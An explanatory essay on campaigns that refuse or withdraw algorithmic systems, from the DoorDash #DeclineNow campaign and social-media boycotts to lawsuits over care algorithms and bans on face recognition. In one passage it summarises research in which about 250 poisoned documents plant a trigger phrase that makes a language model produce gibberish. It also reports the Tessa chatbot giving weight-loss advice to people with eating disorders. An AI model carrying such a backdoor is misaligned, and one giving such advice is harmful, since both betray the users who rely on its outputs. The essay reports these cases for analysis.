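In 2019, two couriers for DoorDash, the largest American food delivery service, started #DeclineNow, a campaign to turn down any order that paid less than $7. They believed the software offered a declined order to another courier for slightly more. Their Facebook group grew to more than 26,000 members, according to Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*.

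Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the campaign in *Decline Now*. In their model, an order starts at $4 and rises by 25 cents each time a driver declines it, and each offer goes to a random idle driver. Members accept only at $7, while other drivers accept any offer. One order arrives every minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver, so 30 drivers can handle all the orders.

If there are 30 drivers or fewer, every driver is always busy and makes two deliveries an hour. After $3.60 in car costs per order, a member earns $6.80 an hour and a non-member earns 80 cents. Non-members gain nothing from the campaign because no other driver is available to turn down an order before it reaches them.

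When there are more drivers than the orders require, an order has to go to 13 members in a row before one of them accepts it at $7. If 90 per cent of idle drivers are members, that happens only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise a non-member takes the order first, often for more than $4 because members have already declined it. Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver always gains from the campaign. But when the surplus of drivers is large, members lose work by refusing orders, and non-members get the higher pay. Members do better than non-members only if the surplus is small, though the larger the membership, the larger the surplus can be.

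Driver surpluses are common. Sigg and colleagues cite a study that found between 200 and 650 ride-hail drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. They propose that members work in shifts. If 80 of 100 drivers are members and split into two shifts, only 60 drivers are on the road at once, so each has a better chance of getting an order. Shifts also leave fewer members available to turn down low-paying orders, and in the simulations they helped only when membership was large enough.

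Drivers in the Facebook group ran a test in which those who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before costs, and those who declined low-paying orders earned $21.15. Sigg and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategy works. The test shows that being selective can raise a driver's earnings, but a driver might earn more by choosing better orders even if nobody else declined any, so it is weak evidence of the campaign's effect on pay in general. Sigg and colleagues also assume in their model that DoorDash keeps raising its offers, though the company could change that rule.

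### The price of leaving Instagram alone

Social media users have another reason to wait for others, since people who leave alone lose touch with everyone who stays. To measure this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine what they were paid.

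The students then considered a larger deactivation, covering all the participants at their university. The researchers said they would carry it out if two-thirds of the students there signed up.

| Average valuation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users want to leave if the researchers also pay the others to leave | $40 | $36 |
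| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Amount people without an account would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |

Many users were therefore on a platform they would rather nobody used. By this measure, 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep those apps, so a general dislike of technology companies does not explain the results. The figures come from the 2023 draft, and the version Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025 reaches the same overall conclusion.

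As the second row of the table shows, students still wanted $40 to leave TikTok when the others were leaving too, only about a third less than they wanted for leaving alone. Some may have been thinking of friends elsewhere who would still be on the app. But the result suggests that a promise that others will quit is not enough to sustain a voluntary boycott, and that people who would happily vote for everyone to leave might still break a pledge to do so. A rule that applied to everyone would avoid that problem, but then an authority would be doing the refusing rather than the users.

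### Chatbots and the web they learn from

These results apply only partly to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nicholas Vincent, who led the film simulations, discusses the AI systems of 2026 in the essay *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*. He concedes that enormous training sets make each person's contribution matter less, so it is harder than ever to harm a model's general abilities by withholding data.

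In the larger film dataset, most of the loss came from strikers who gave up their own recommendations. But chatbot users who stop a company from training on their conversations still get answers from the same model, so the company loses only what it would have learned from them.

Websites can withhold far more data than individuals can, and many in the IPTC survey barred Common Crawl, whose archive AI developers have often used. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models with and without the pages of sites that had opted out. Leaving those pages out barely affected the models' general knowledge, presumably because other sites contained the same information. But performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedical research when the researchers excluded the major publishers.

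This fits Vincent's argument that experts have more power than the general public. As companies apply AI to more specialised work, they need data and people to judge the results, and only a handful of people may be qualified to provide either. Ten such people could withhold something a company cannot easily replace. Vincent offers no measurements and acknowledges that companies will try to get around the problem with licensed and machine-generated data.

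Altering data looks more powerful here too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. About the same number worked for models of different sizes, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. However, a hidden trigger for gibberish is a much smaller effect than a change in how a company behaves. Sigg and colleagues mention American fan fiction writers who published irreverent stories in 2023 to confuse the companies collecting their work, but do not report any effect on a model.

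Chatbot users can also leave. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI, claimed 1.5 million participants around the time of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Vincent's essay. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the campaign was a youth-led movement with broader complaints about OpenAI's power and ambitions. That month, the campaign said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Both totals come from the campaign, and they may measure different things.

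For comparison, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT had just reached a billion monthly app users. If everyone who pledged had left, the app would have lost fewer than one user in a thousand. Its revenue could have fallen by a larger share, since the company loses more money when a subscriber leaves than when a free user does.

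ChatGPT's market share fell below 50 per cent for the first time that June, but not necessarily because of the boycott. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, describes consumers increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, perhaps because it is cheaper, better or already on their phones. Estimating the boycott's effect would require cancellation records, ideally with people's reasons for leaving.

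Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving Instagram, because a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends use another one. Vincent adds that people can export their conversations and switch with little trouble. But this independence from friends' choices also makes a boycott harder to spread, since one person's departure gives friends no practical reason to follow. Where people go also matters, because anyone who left ChatGPT for Gemini over OpenAI's Pentagon contract moved to a company that had accepted the same "any lawful use" standard.

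## When refusal leads to a system being withdrawn

A campaign can persuade or force an organisation to stop using a system, even if it doesn't make the system work any worse. The number of people who refuse then matters less than who makes the decision and what influences them. Only seven people sued Arkansas over RUGS, its home-care algorithm, and they won a ruling that barred the state from using it on anyone.

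*The Fall of an Algorithm* is the closest study of how decisions to withdraw a system come about. Johnson and colleagues traced campaigns against 40 automated systems. They count a system as abandoned whether its owner gave it up voluntarily or a court or council ordered the owner to stop using it.

### Forty campaigns

Johnson and colleagues began with cases they knew from research on refusing algorithms. They then read every report posted before 2024 in three databases of harm caused by AI and other software, one of which covers Latin America. Academic colleagues and members of a group that campaigns against surveillance suggested more cases. Because most of these cases were American or European, they also searched the web for campaigns in countries such as Korea, Argentina, Jordan and India. A case qualified if an organisation had abandoned a harmful system, or if critics had called on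 it to do so.

They chose 40 cases from this pool, across fields such as policing, welfare, hiring, housing and chatbots. Within each field they preferred cases with plenty of public documents, and they stopped adding cases when they no longer found new kinds of event. When they wrote, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems and were still using the other 16.

This is not a success rate of 60 per cent, because a complaint that changed nothing and that no journalist covered had almost no chance of entering the sample. The searches were also in English. A product counts as abandoned if just one customer gave it up, so the 24 include PredPol, software for predicting where crimes will happen, which some American police departments dropped and others kept.

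The sample is more useful for showing how withdrawals happen. For each case the researchers listed the main events by month and year, then looked for kinds of event that recurred. They found six phases, which they call the "6 D's":

- **Discovery:** people learn that a system exists, or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence about how it works and whom it affects.
- **Dissemination:** they spread the news, through the press, social media or protests.
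- **Dialogue:** the algorithm owner responds to them, or refuses to.
- **Decision:** someone with authority repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone.
- **Death:** the owner stops using an abandoned system, and people deal with what it has left behind.

Campaigns can skip, repeat or reorder the phases. Johnson and colleagues do not offer the list as instructions, and following it would not guarantee success, since the campaigns that failed went through many of the same phases.

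### The Tessa chatbot

One of the quickest withdrawals was of Tessa, a chatbot run for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Psychologists designed it to help prevent eating disorders, using only prewritten replies. NEDA released it in February 2022. That year Cass, Tessa's operator, added a feature that let the chatbot generate new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Cass said the contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it.

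Discovery happened more than once. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, advice that can encourage the thinking behind an eating disorder. The wording soon disappeared, but Tessa remained in use. On 24 May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that NEDA was closing the telephone helpline it had run for more than 20 years and promoting the chatbot. The helpline's staff had recently decided to form a union. Johnson and colleagues date the discovery phase from the NPR report and omit Ostroff's complaint.

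Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, read about the plan and tried Tessa. She needed only one conversation to diagnose the problem. When she asked for details, the chatbot suggested losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She posted screenshots on Instagram, where they spread widely. Her dialogue with NEDA began badly when one of its vice-presidents commented under the post and accused her of lying. Other users were outraged, and the vice-president deleted the comment and retracted it.

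NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell had sent the charity her screenshots. It announced on Instagram that the program might have given harmful information and was down "until further notice". Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa had been due to take over from the helpline's staff on 1 June. The withdrawal did not bring back the helpline. When Ostroff asked what would happen to the people who had relied on it, NEDA's chief executive pointed to a screening questionnaire, a map of other services, and programmes still in development.

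Ostroff's complaint in October led to a small repair that few people heard about, while Maxwell's in May led to the chatbot's withdrawal. Publicity probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Advice to cut 1,000 calories a day is more dangerous to someone with an eating disorder than a tip about snacks, and by May NEDA was already under attack over the helpline. Tessa was also easy to switch off because it was free and no other service depended on it.

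### What helps a campaign

Some systems in the sample were withdrawn within days, and others lasted for years. Johnson and colleagues compared the two groups and identified seven factors that seemed to matter.

| Factor | Withdrawal tends to be easier when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people harmed use the system themselves and know it is there | A Korean company withdrew its chatbot Lee-Luda 20 days after launch, when users complained of hate speech |
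| Value proposition | The owner says openly what the system is for, so critics can dispute it | YieldStar, software that suggests rents, promised landlords higher returns |
| Dependence | Few other processes rely on the system | Chatbots are easier to switch off than software that allots care |
| Public notice | The owner announces its plans early | Missouri published a plan for a care algorithm and later dropped it |
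| Access | Outsiders can test the system | An audit called Gender Shades measured how facial recognition performed by race and gender, and organisations cited it when they suspended sales or use |
| Visible criticism | The press or social media take up the complaint | Oregon stopped using a child protection tool two weeks after a critical news story |
| Oversight and law | Lawmakers are willing to write new rules, or a regulator can enforce existing ones | The council of Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city employees from using facial recognition |

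Early notice made a particularly large difference. Missouri invited comments on its algorithm before using it to decide who qualified for home care. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to fill in the proposed assessment for 1,200 patients, and found that a large group of people would lose care. The state gave up the plan before anyone lost care. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, the police had been testing crime-prediction software for 20 months before the public learned of it from a research paper evaluating the trial.

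People who are subjects of a system rather than its users are usually at a disadvantage, but the students graded by the British exam algorithm of 2020 were an exception. The government dropped the algorithm within about a week. The students all received their results at once and could compare them with what their teachers had expected, so they discovered the problem almost immediately. This suggests that subjects often struggle mainly because they do not know a system exists or cannot see that others have the same complaint.

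The exam grades also complicate the point about dependence. A great deal relied on the algorithm because universities were waiting for the results, but teachers' own grades were already available to replace it. Officials can quickly withdraw even an important system if they have an alternative. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations plan and budget for doing without an algorithm before they adopt it.

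A system can last for years when most of the seven factors favour its owner. Jordan's government, for example, has used an algorithm since 2019, with World Bank funding, to decide which poor families receive cash. The algorithm considers 57 indicators, which officials declined to disclose in full. Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation, investigated for well over a year and reported in 2023 that the algorithm wrongly excluded people in need. Officials had already stopped using it to set how much each family got, after complaints that the amounts were arbitrary, but they kept using it to decide who was eligible.

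Johnson and colleagues write that owners were "significantly more likely" to respond promptly to highly visible criticism, and that complaints settled in private were significantly less likely to end a system. They report no statistical test, though "significantly" can suggest one, and they don't give the counts needed to run one. Such a test would be hard to interpret anyway, because they preferred well-documented campaigns and so had few obscure ones for comparison. Press coverage may also follow success rather than cause it, because a company about to give in makes a good story.

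The claim about publicity is still plausible, and some of their cases show how publicity could work. Zoom did not respond to users who complained that its virtual backgrounds failed on darker skin until one tweet about the problem went viral. It then invited the man who wrote the tweet to a private call. The call convinced him that the company was serious, but nobody else could find out what it had promised or hold it to that.

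### Owners who choose to stop

Most of the abandoned systems in the sample ended because the organisation that built or used them decided to stop. Twitter stopped using photo-cropping software after users showed that it seemed to favour white faces. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition on customers in more than 200 shops. It stopped in 2020 when Reuters exposed the practice, three years before the Federal Trade Commission imposed a five-year ban on the company's use of the technology.

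A "choice" can be made under very different amounts of pressure. At Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, the landlord planned to install facial recognition at the entrances. No tenant could have refused it alone without moving out or finding another way into the building. The tenants worked with a legal group and protested outside. Because the apartments were rent-regulated, the landlord needed approval from the state's housing agency, and the tenants filed objections with it. The landlord dropped the plan in 2019, before installing anything.

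The landlord made that choice, but it faced organised tenants and a regulator that might have refused permission. The tenants also had the advantage of living in one place. In the sample, critics held street protests only against systems tied to a specific place, while the scattered users of a chatbot or a video service campaigned online.

Johnson and colleagues found relatively few public statements of why an organisation had abandoned a system, and those they found often mentioned harm. A company has good reason to cite harm rather than financial losses, because doing so makes it look responsive to criticism. The researchers relied on news reports and public records, and they suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts sometimes influenced decisions in ways those sources would not show.

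A second study gives some evidence of governments' reasons. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for government systems that officials had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts in different countries for examples and searched media coverage and official documents, mostly during 2020. They found 61 systems and recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision.

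| Factor in the decision | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
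| Problems with purchasing or ownership | 6 |

(The researchers also recorded three decisions by companies to stop offering a system, and five other factors.)

The most common reason was that the software did not do what officials had bought it to do. Criticism or protest from outside government was a factor in 26 cases. Redden and colleagues recorded no such influence on more than half of the cancellations, so refusal does not account for all of them.

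The categories overlap more than they appear to, though. Campaigners and journalists may supply the evidence that makes an official doubt a system, and the resulting decision could be recorded as one about effectiveness. Outside pressure also seems to matter more once a system is running. Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after starting to use them, 17 had attracted investigative or critical coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

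Officials can also find faults themselves if they look early enough. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside experts to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, during its trial, and decided not to adopt it. This decision did not require anyone to refuse the system. But only 12 of the 61 systems ended during development or after a pilot, while 31 ended after officials had put them into use. Redden and colleagues classed the remaining 18 as pre-emptive moratoriums and bans.

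Redden and colleagues included only systems that governments had paused or cancelled, so they cannot tell what distinguished these from systems that stayed in use. Johnson and colleagues included systems that stayed in use, but they defined abandonment by its connection to harm, so they would not count a system that an agency dropped merely because it was useless. Neither study can show what proportion of systems governments withdraw, because few governments publish a list of the ones they use.

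### What a court can stop

When an owner refuses to withdraw a system, critics may sue. In the sample, withdrawals ordered by a court or regulator all took a long time, often several years. This is partly because courts are slow, and partly because owners who give in after a week of bad publicity never go before a judge, so the cases that reach court involve owners who hold out longer.

In January 2016 Arkansas began to use RUGS instead of nurses' judgement to allot hours of care. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the campaign against RUGS. The seven people who sued in January 2017 put their average loss at 43 per cent of their hours, according to Justia's summary of one stage of the case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

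Within two weeks, the judge protected the seven plaintiffs from further cuts, but everybody else had to wait. In the meantime, the plaintiffs' lawyers held workshops across the state and explained the algorithm in live broadcasts on Facebook. Clients let the lawyers film their daily lives, and at least 30,000 people saw the videos. A local television journalist also made a three-part series. The publicity brought legislators into the dispute.

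In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using RUGS for anyone. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court found that the department's notice of the new method had not told the public how important the change was. The ruling did not depend on whether the algorithm was accurate or fair, and the state could have used RUGS again once it had adopted the rule properly.

The department promptly tried to continue through an emergency rule. The same judge held the department in contempt of court a week after his ruling, Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding, although the chief justice wrote in dissent that the department seemed to have "circumvented" the order by going to the legislature, according to Arkansas Online.

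Returning to the nurses was not simple either. Federal officials, who pay for much of Medicaid, had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective method. Arkansas Online reported that one of them told the state it could not let nurses allot hours at their own discretion. The state depended on the algorithm because it could not switch it off without upsetting its agreement with the federal government.

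Arkansas legislators told the department to get rid of RUGS. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) records that the department adopted a new rule and the judge then lifted his ban. The replacement was simpler but still used algorithms, and it classed 30 per cent of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to the later part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. The state had therefore turned off the original algorithm but had not gone back to human assessment, although the person who challenged it had asked for both.

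Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut. Johnson and colleagues connect the payment with RUGS, but it settled a suit filed in 2019 over the later system, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) shows.

A case in Idaho is the usual example of how much a lawsuit costs. In 2012 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho found that the state had reduced their Medicaid budgets, some by more than 30 per cent. The state refused to explain its method, calling it a "trade secret". Thirteen people sued, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

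Their lawyer described what followed to a US Senate committee (Eppink, 2023, *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*). Officials who gave evidence each named somebody else who might understand the formulas, until the referrals formed a circle. Experts found that more than two-thirds of the records behind the formulas were wrong, incomplete, mismatched or unbelievable. The court concluded that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15 per cent of people. In 2016 it ruled them unconstitutional because they arbitrarily took away people's support.

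Winning that ruling and the settlement that followed took more than $40,000 in expert fees and more than 2,000 hours of work by attorneys and paralegals. (Johnson and colleagues attribute all the hours to attorneys.) No one who qualifies for Medicaid could pay for that. Still, the lawsuit protected far more money than it cost. The ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* reports that a court order during the case restored about $30 million a year in support, and that the case represented about 4,000 people.

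The need for luck and time was a bigger obstacle than money. Eppink called it a coincidence that the clients had found a legal aid lawyer who was free to take the case and naive enough to write and ask how the budgets worked. Winning in court also did not end automation. The judge ordered Idaho to overhaul its system rather than abandon it, and the state chose a new assessment whose publisher would not let people on Medicaid see the manual. As of November 2025, the state had still not introduced a fair system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, even though the court had appointed an official in 2024 to speed up the process.

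The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefits fraud. Civil rights organisations sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI had falsely labelled thousands of poor residents as fraudsters, but they seem to be thinking of a separate scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families who received childcare benefits. The court objected that the law allowed a serious intrusion without enough openness or safeguards, and that objection would have applied even if SyRI had made no mistakes.

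The grounds of a ruling therefore affect how much it achieves. Arkansas could fix a faulty notice by publishing a better one, and Idaho could try to write better formulas. The Dutch government would have needed a different law to keep SyRI, and announcing the system properly or improving its predictions would not have been enough. However, plaintiffs can't always choose their grounds, and a person about to lose the help they need to get out of bed will sensibly use whichever argument is likely to win soonest.

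Lawyers were still bringing such cases in 2026. In May, four groups sued Nebraska over a new assessment that uses an algorithm to cut home care, according to the National Health Law Program, one of the four. The others include Legal Aid of Nebraska and TechTonic Justice, which was founded by the lawyer who led the Arkansas campaign. The people affected in Nebraska had to start again in another court ten years after RUGS, though with more experienced help.

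### Bans

A ban removes the need to fight each system separately. Johnson and colleagues argue that passing a law against a type of algorithm takes "far less time" and money than asking a court to apply existing laws. They recommend that lawmakers act before anyone uses the technology, as Somerville did when its council voted unanimously in 2019 to bar city employees from using facial recognition.

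Getting a ban to a vote usually takes a long time, though passing the law may be quick. Redden and colleagues counted nine cases in which city councils had banned facial recognition or predictive policing, and found that civil society organisations had campaigned for years beforehand. In Pittsburgh, students at Carnegie Mellon University began organising after they learned in October 2018 that researchers there had helped the police predict crime. They requested records and, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020, launched a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The council passed its ban in September 2020, almost two years after the students' discovery. By comparison, the plaintiffs in Arkansas got a statewide ruling less than 16 months after filing their lawsuit.

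The better argument for bans is that they cover more than lawsuits do. A lawsuit needs someone the system has already harmed, and it usually concerns one product. Pittsburgh's ban applied to any predictive policing or facial recognition technology, whoever sold it. The city had already announced the end of its experiment, so the ban mainly prevented the police from starting another system.

For the same reason, a ban may not involve a withdrawal. The 18 moratoriums and bans that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive mostly concerned facial recognition, and some of those places may have had no system to withdraw. The researchers note, however, that police forces could have tried the technology through outside companies such as Clearview AI without telling anyone.

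Bans also need political support, whereas a few people with a good case can defeat even a popular system in court. American police unions and conservative groups have lobbied against bans on facial recognition. In a survey in India, 60 per cent of respondents supported using the technology to identify protesters, which makes it hard to campaign for a ban there.

The newest ban applies across the whole European Union, which has prohibited "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). These apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. An amendment that took effect in July added the ban to the EU's AI Act, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

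Other routes to withdrawal work poorly against these apps. The people in the pictures may never learn which app somebody used, and they have no account to close or data to withhold. The users have no complaint because the apps do what they want, and the owners may be making money from what critics object to. Publicity could even attract customers. A legal prohibition does not depend on the users or the owners changing their minds.

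The ban may also do more than earlier ones to restrict suppliers. All the relevant laws that Johnson and colleagues found restricted the use of a technology but not its development, while the AI Act's prohibitions generally apply both to companies that put a system on the European market and to those who use it. Authorities still have to find the companies, some of which may be outside Europe, and by early December they'd had only a few days to begin.

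## Whether withdrawal shifts power or only moves the system

A system that one organisation withdraws may continue elsewhere or return to the same place under another name. Its opponents have still ended one use of it, but they may have no more say over the next system than they had over the last. If a power shift is a lasting change in who decides about a system or who bears its burdens, four tests can help show whether a withdrawal has produced one.

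| Test | What would count as a shift | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides next time? | The people affected, or officials who answer to them, must approve any replacement | The same managers choose a replacement in private |
| Do the people harmed get compensation? | They get back money or opportunities, and somebody reviews past decisions | The system stops, but its past decisions stand |
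| Is the vendor liable? | The company that built the system pays, or has to change what it sells | Only the customer pays, or nobody does |
| Does the withdrawal last? | The system and its close substitutes stay out of use for years | It returns under a new name, supplier or law |

Vendor liability matters, even if it may seem the least important of the four tests, because a company that loses one customer and pays no damages can recover by finding another. A withdrawal that fails all four tests may still be worthwhile, because a disabled person who gets proper care again is better off regardless of who writes the next formula.

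### What became of PredPol

PredPol used records of past crimes to identify small areas where more were likely, so that police could patrol them. The Los Angeles police helped to develop the method, and local campaigners opposed it for years. When the department dropped the software in April 2020, its chief cited the cost during the pandemic. In giving that reason, the department did not concede that anyone else should have a say in choosing its next program. Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, reported that a newer effort in Los Angeles shared many of the old programs' flaws.

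Johnson and colleagues write that PredPol renamed itself Geolitica one month after losing Los Angeles as a customer. The gap was closer to a year, since The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021) dates the new name to March 2021, so it is less certain that the loss prompted the change. Still, the company also replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing", which suggests that the old phrase had become a liability.

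PredPol had plenty of other customers. The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions that the company had supplied to 38 law enforcement agencies over nearly three years. Palo Alto also gave up PredPol, but public records requests revealed contracts with dozens of other American cities, many previously undisclosed. Residents had little chance to campaign against the software when they didn't know their police had bought it.

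In 2023 Geolitica sold intellectual property to SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. EFF, an American digital rights group, noted that SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, the other major predictive policing product, in 2018. Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintained versions of Geolitica's algorithms when they wrote.

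ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's current product for directing patrols, is not simply PredPol renamed. *What is ResourceRouter?*, an article in the local newsletter Worcester Sucks, explains that Worcester, Massachusetts, contracted for an earlier version, ShotSpotter Connect, in 2021. This was two years before the Geolitica deal, so the product is probably based more on HunchLab than on PredPol.

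ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled in 2024, according to SoundThinking (2025). The company did not say how many customers it had, so the increase may have been small. It credited the growth to features that send officers information such as building gate codes and warrants, so some police forces may have bought ResourceRouter for reasons other than prediction. In its results for 2025, SoundThinking still described ResourceRouter as software that directs patrols. By August 2026, SoundThinking (2026) had lowered its revenue forecast for the year to between $99 million and $100 million. It partly blamed a more difficult "procurement environment", which could equally mean tight budgets or public opposition.

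Los Angeles's withdrawal lasted in the narrow sense that no company now sells PredPol under that name. A withdrawal from ShotSpotter may not last even in that sense. The Marshall Project (2023) reported that Suffolk County, on Long Island, removed the microphones in 2019 but by May 2023 was holding community meetings before bringing them back. ShotSpotter had customers in 88 cities at the end of 2017 and in more than 151 five years later, even though cities such as Seattle were pulling back. Federal pandemic relief paid for much of the recent growth, so a local campaign that wins on grounds of cost can lose again when somebody else offers to pay.

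### The algorithmic imprint

Some effects of a system continue after everyone stops using it. Upol Ehsan and colleagues call these effects the "algorithmic imprint". They developed the idea by studying how the British exam algorithm of 2020 affected people in Bangladesh, where some students take British A-levels. They argue that removing the algorithm did not undo its effects on students, teachers and parents.

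An imprint can take several forms. An agency may keep collecting the data it first gathered for the algorithm, its staff may keep the habits they learned while using it, and people outside the agency may come to regard scoring as normal. All of this can continue without the original software, so a campaign that demands only the software's removal can succeed and still leave the imprint in place.

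In *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, Blake (2026) reported in September that Milwaukee police no longer use face recognition, but that criminal cases involving their past use of it remain in the courts. A defendant in one of those cases gains nothing from the new policy unless a court is willing to re-examine the old evidence.

Past decisions are the easiest part of an imprint to identify, but most of the owners that Johnson and colleagues studied left them in place when they abandoned a system already in use. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not reconsider résumés that software had rejected, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Britain's exam boards were an exception, since they replaced the algorithm's grades worldwide. In Idaho, a settlement guaranteed that people whose care budgets the state had cut would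 keep receiving their original amounts.

The American transplant network went further than most of these owners when it backdated Black patients' waiting times, although it was repairing a system rather than abandoning one. Repair can therefore undo more of a system's lasting effects than withdrawal does, if the organisation has kept good records and can give back what people lost. That is possible for a care budget, which a state can restore, but not for the years a child spent in foster care.

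### Who pays for past harm

Most of the owners in the sample paid no compensation, and Johnson and colleagues found none that had made amends for non-material harm, such as psychological harm. Arkansas paid a total of $460,000 to three people over cuts made under the successor to RUGS, while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

Johnson and colleagues also write that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to all families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. The sum is right, but it was compensation for the childcare benefits scandal, not for SyRI. In that scandal, the tax authority demanded that parents repay large sums, sometimes over trivial mistakes. Under a scheme the government announced in December 2020, parents who apply and are recognised as victims after an assessment get €30,000, and they can claim more if they lost more. "All families" therefore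 overstates who gets the money.

The tax authority used software to score the risk of fraud, but harsh legislation and suspicious officials also did much of the damage. The government paid large-scale compensation for the harm after a damning parliamentary report, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case is therefore a poor example of what people gain when an organisation withdraws an algorithm.

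Vendors face even less risk. Johnson and colleagues point out that Arkansas paid the whole settlement, while interRAI, which developed the original algorithm, paid nothing. The ruling against RUGS also applied only to the state and did not prevent the method's developer from supplying it elsewhere.

They recommend what the scholar Jacob Metcalf calls "distributed accountability", under which vendors would share responsibility for harm. This would give a vendor a reason to check how customers use its product before selling to the next one. Courts would also have to divide the blame, which may be difficult when an agency has chosen its own settings or ignored the vendor's instructions.

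Some evidence suggests that liability can constrain a vendor whichever customer it sells to. Clearview AI built a face recognition database from photographs on the web, and civil liberties groups sued it under an Illinois law on biometric data. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. A single city could not have achieved that by cancelling its Clearview contract. But police forces outside Illinois could still buy access, so the settlement left much of the company's main market unaffected.

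### Bans on face recognition

Bans should last, since a new police chief or a cheaper product does not cancel a law. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police and other departments from using face recognition. Vice's *Facial recognition is racist* lists six more cities that followed by the end of that year. EFF counted at least 16 further municipalities within three years of San Francisco's vote.

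The movement then slowed, and some places reversed their bans. Virginia stopped local police from using facial recognition in 2021 but replaced the ban a year later with guidelines that allowed broad use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*.

Police elsewhere got around bans that remained in force. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that officers in San Francisco and Austin had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run suspects' photographs through their facial recognition software. According to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*, San Francisco's police had made five such requests since 2019, without getting a match, and Austin's had made at least 13 since 2020.

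Five requests in about five years is very few for a large city, so San Francisco's ban probably prevented most of the searches its police would otherwise have made. But reporters could count only the requests that appeared in police documents. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* quotes Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, as saying, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

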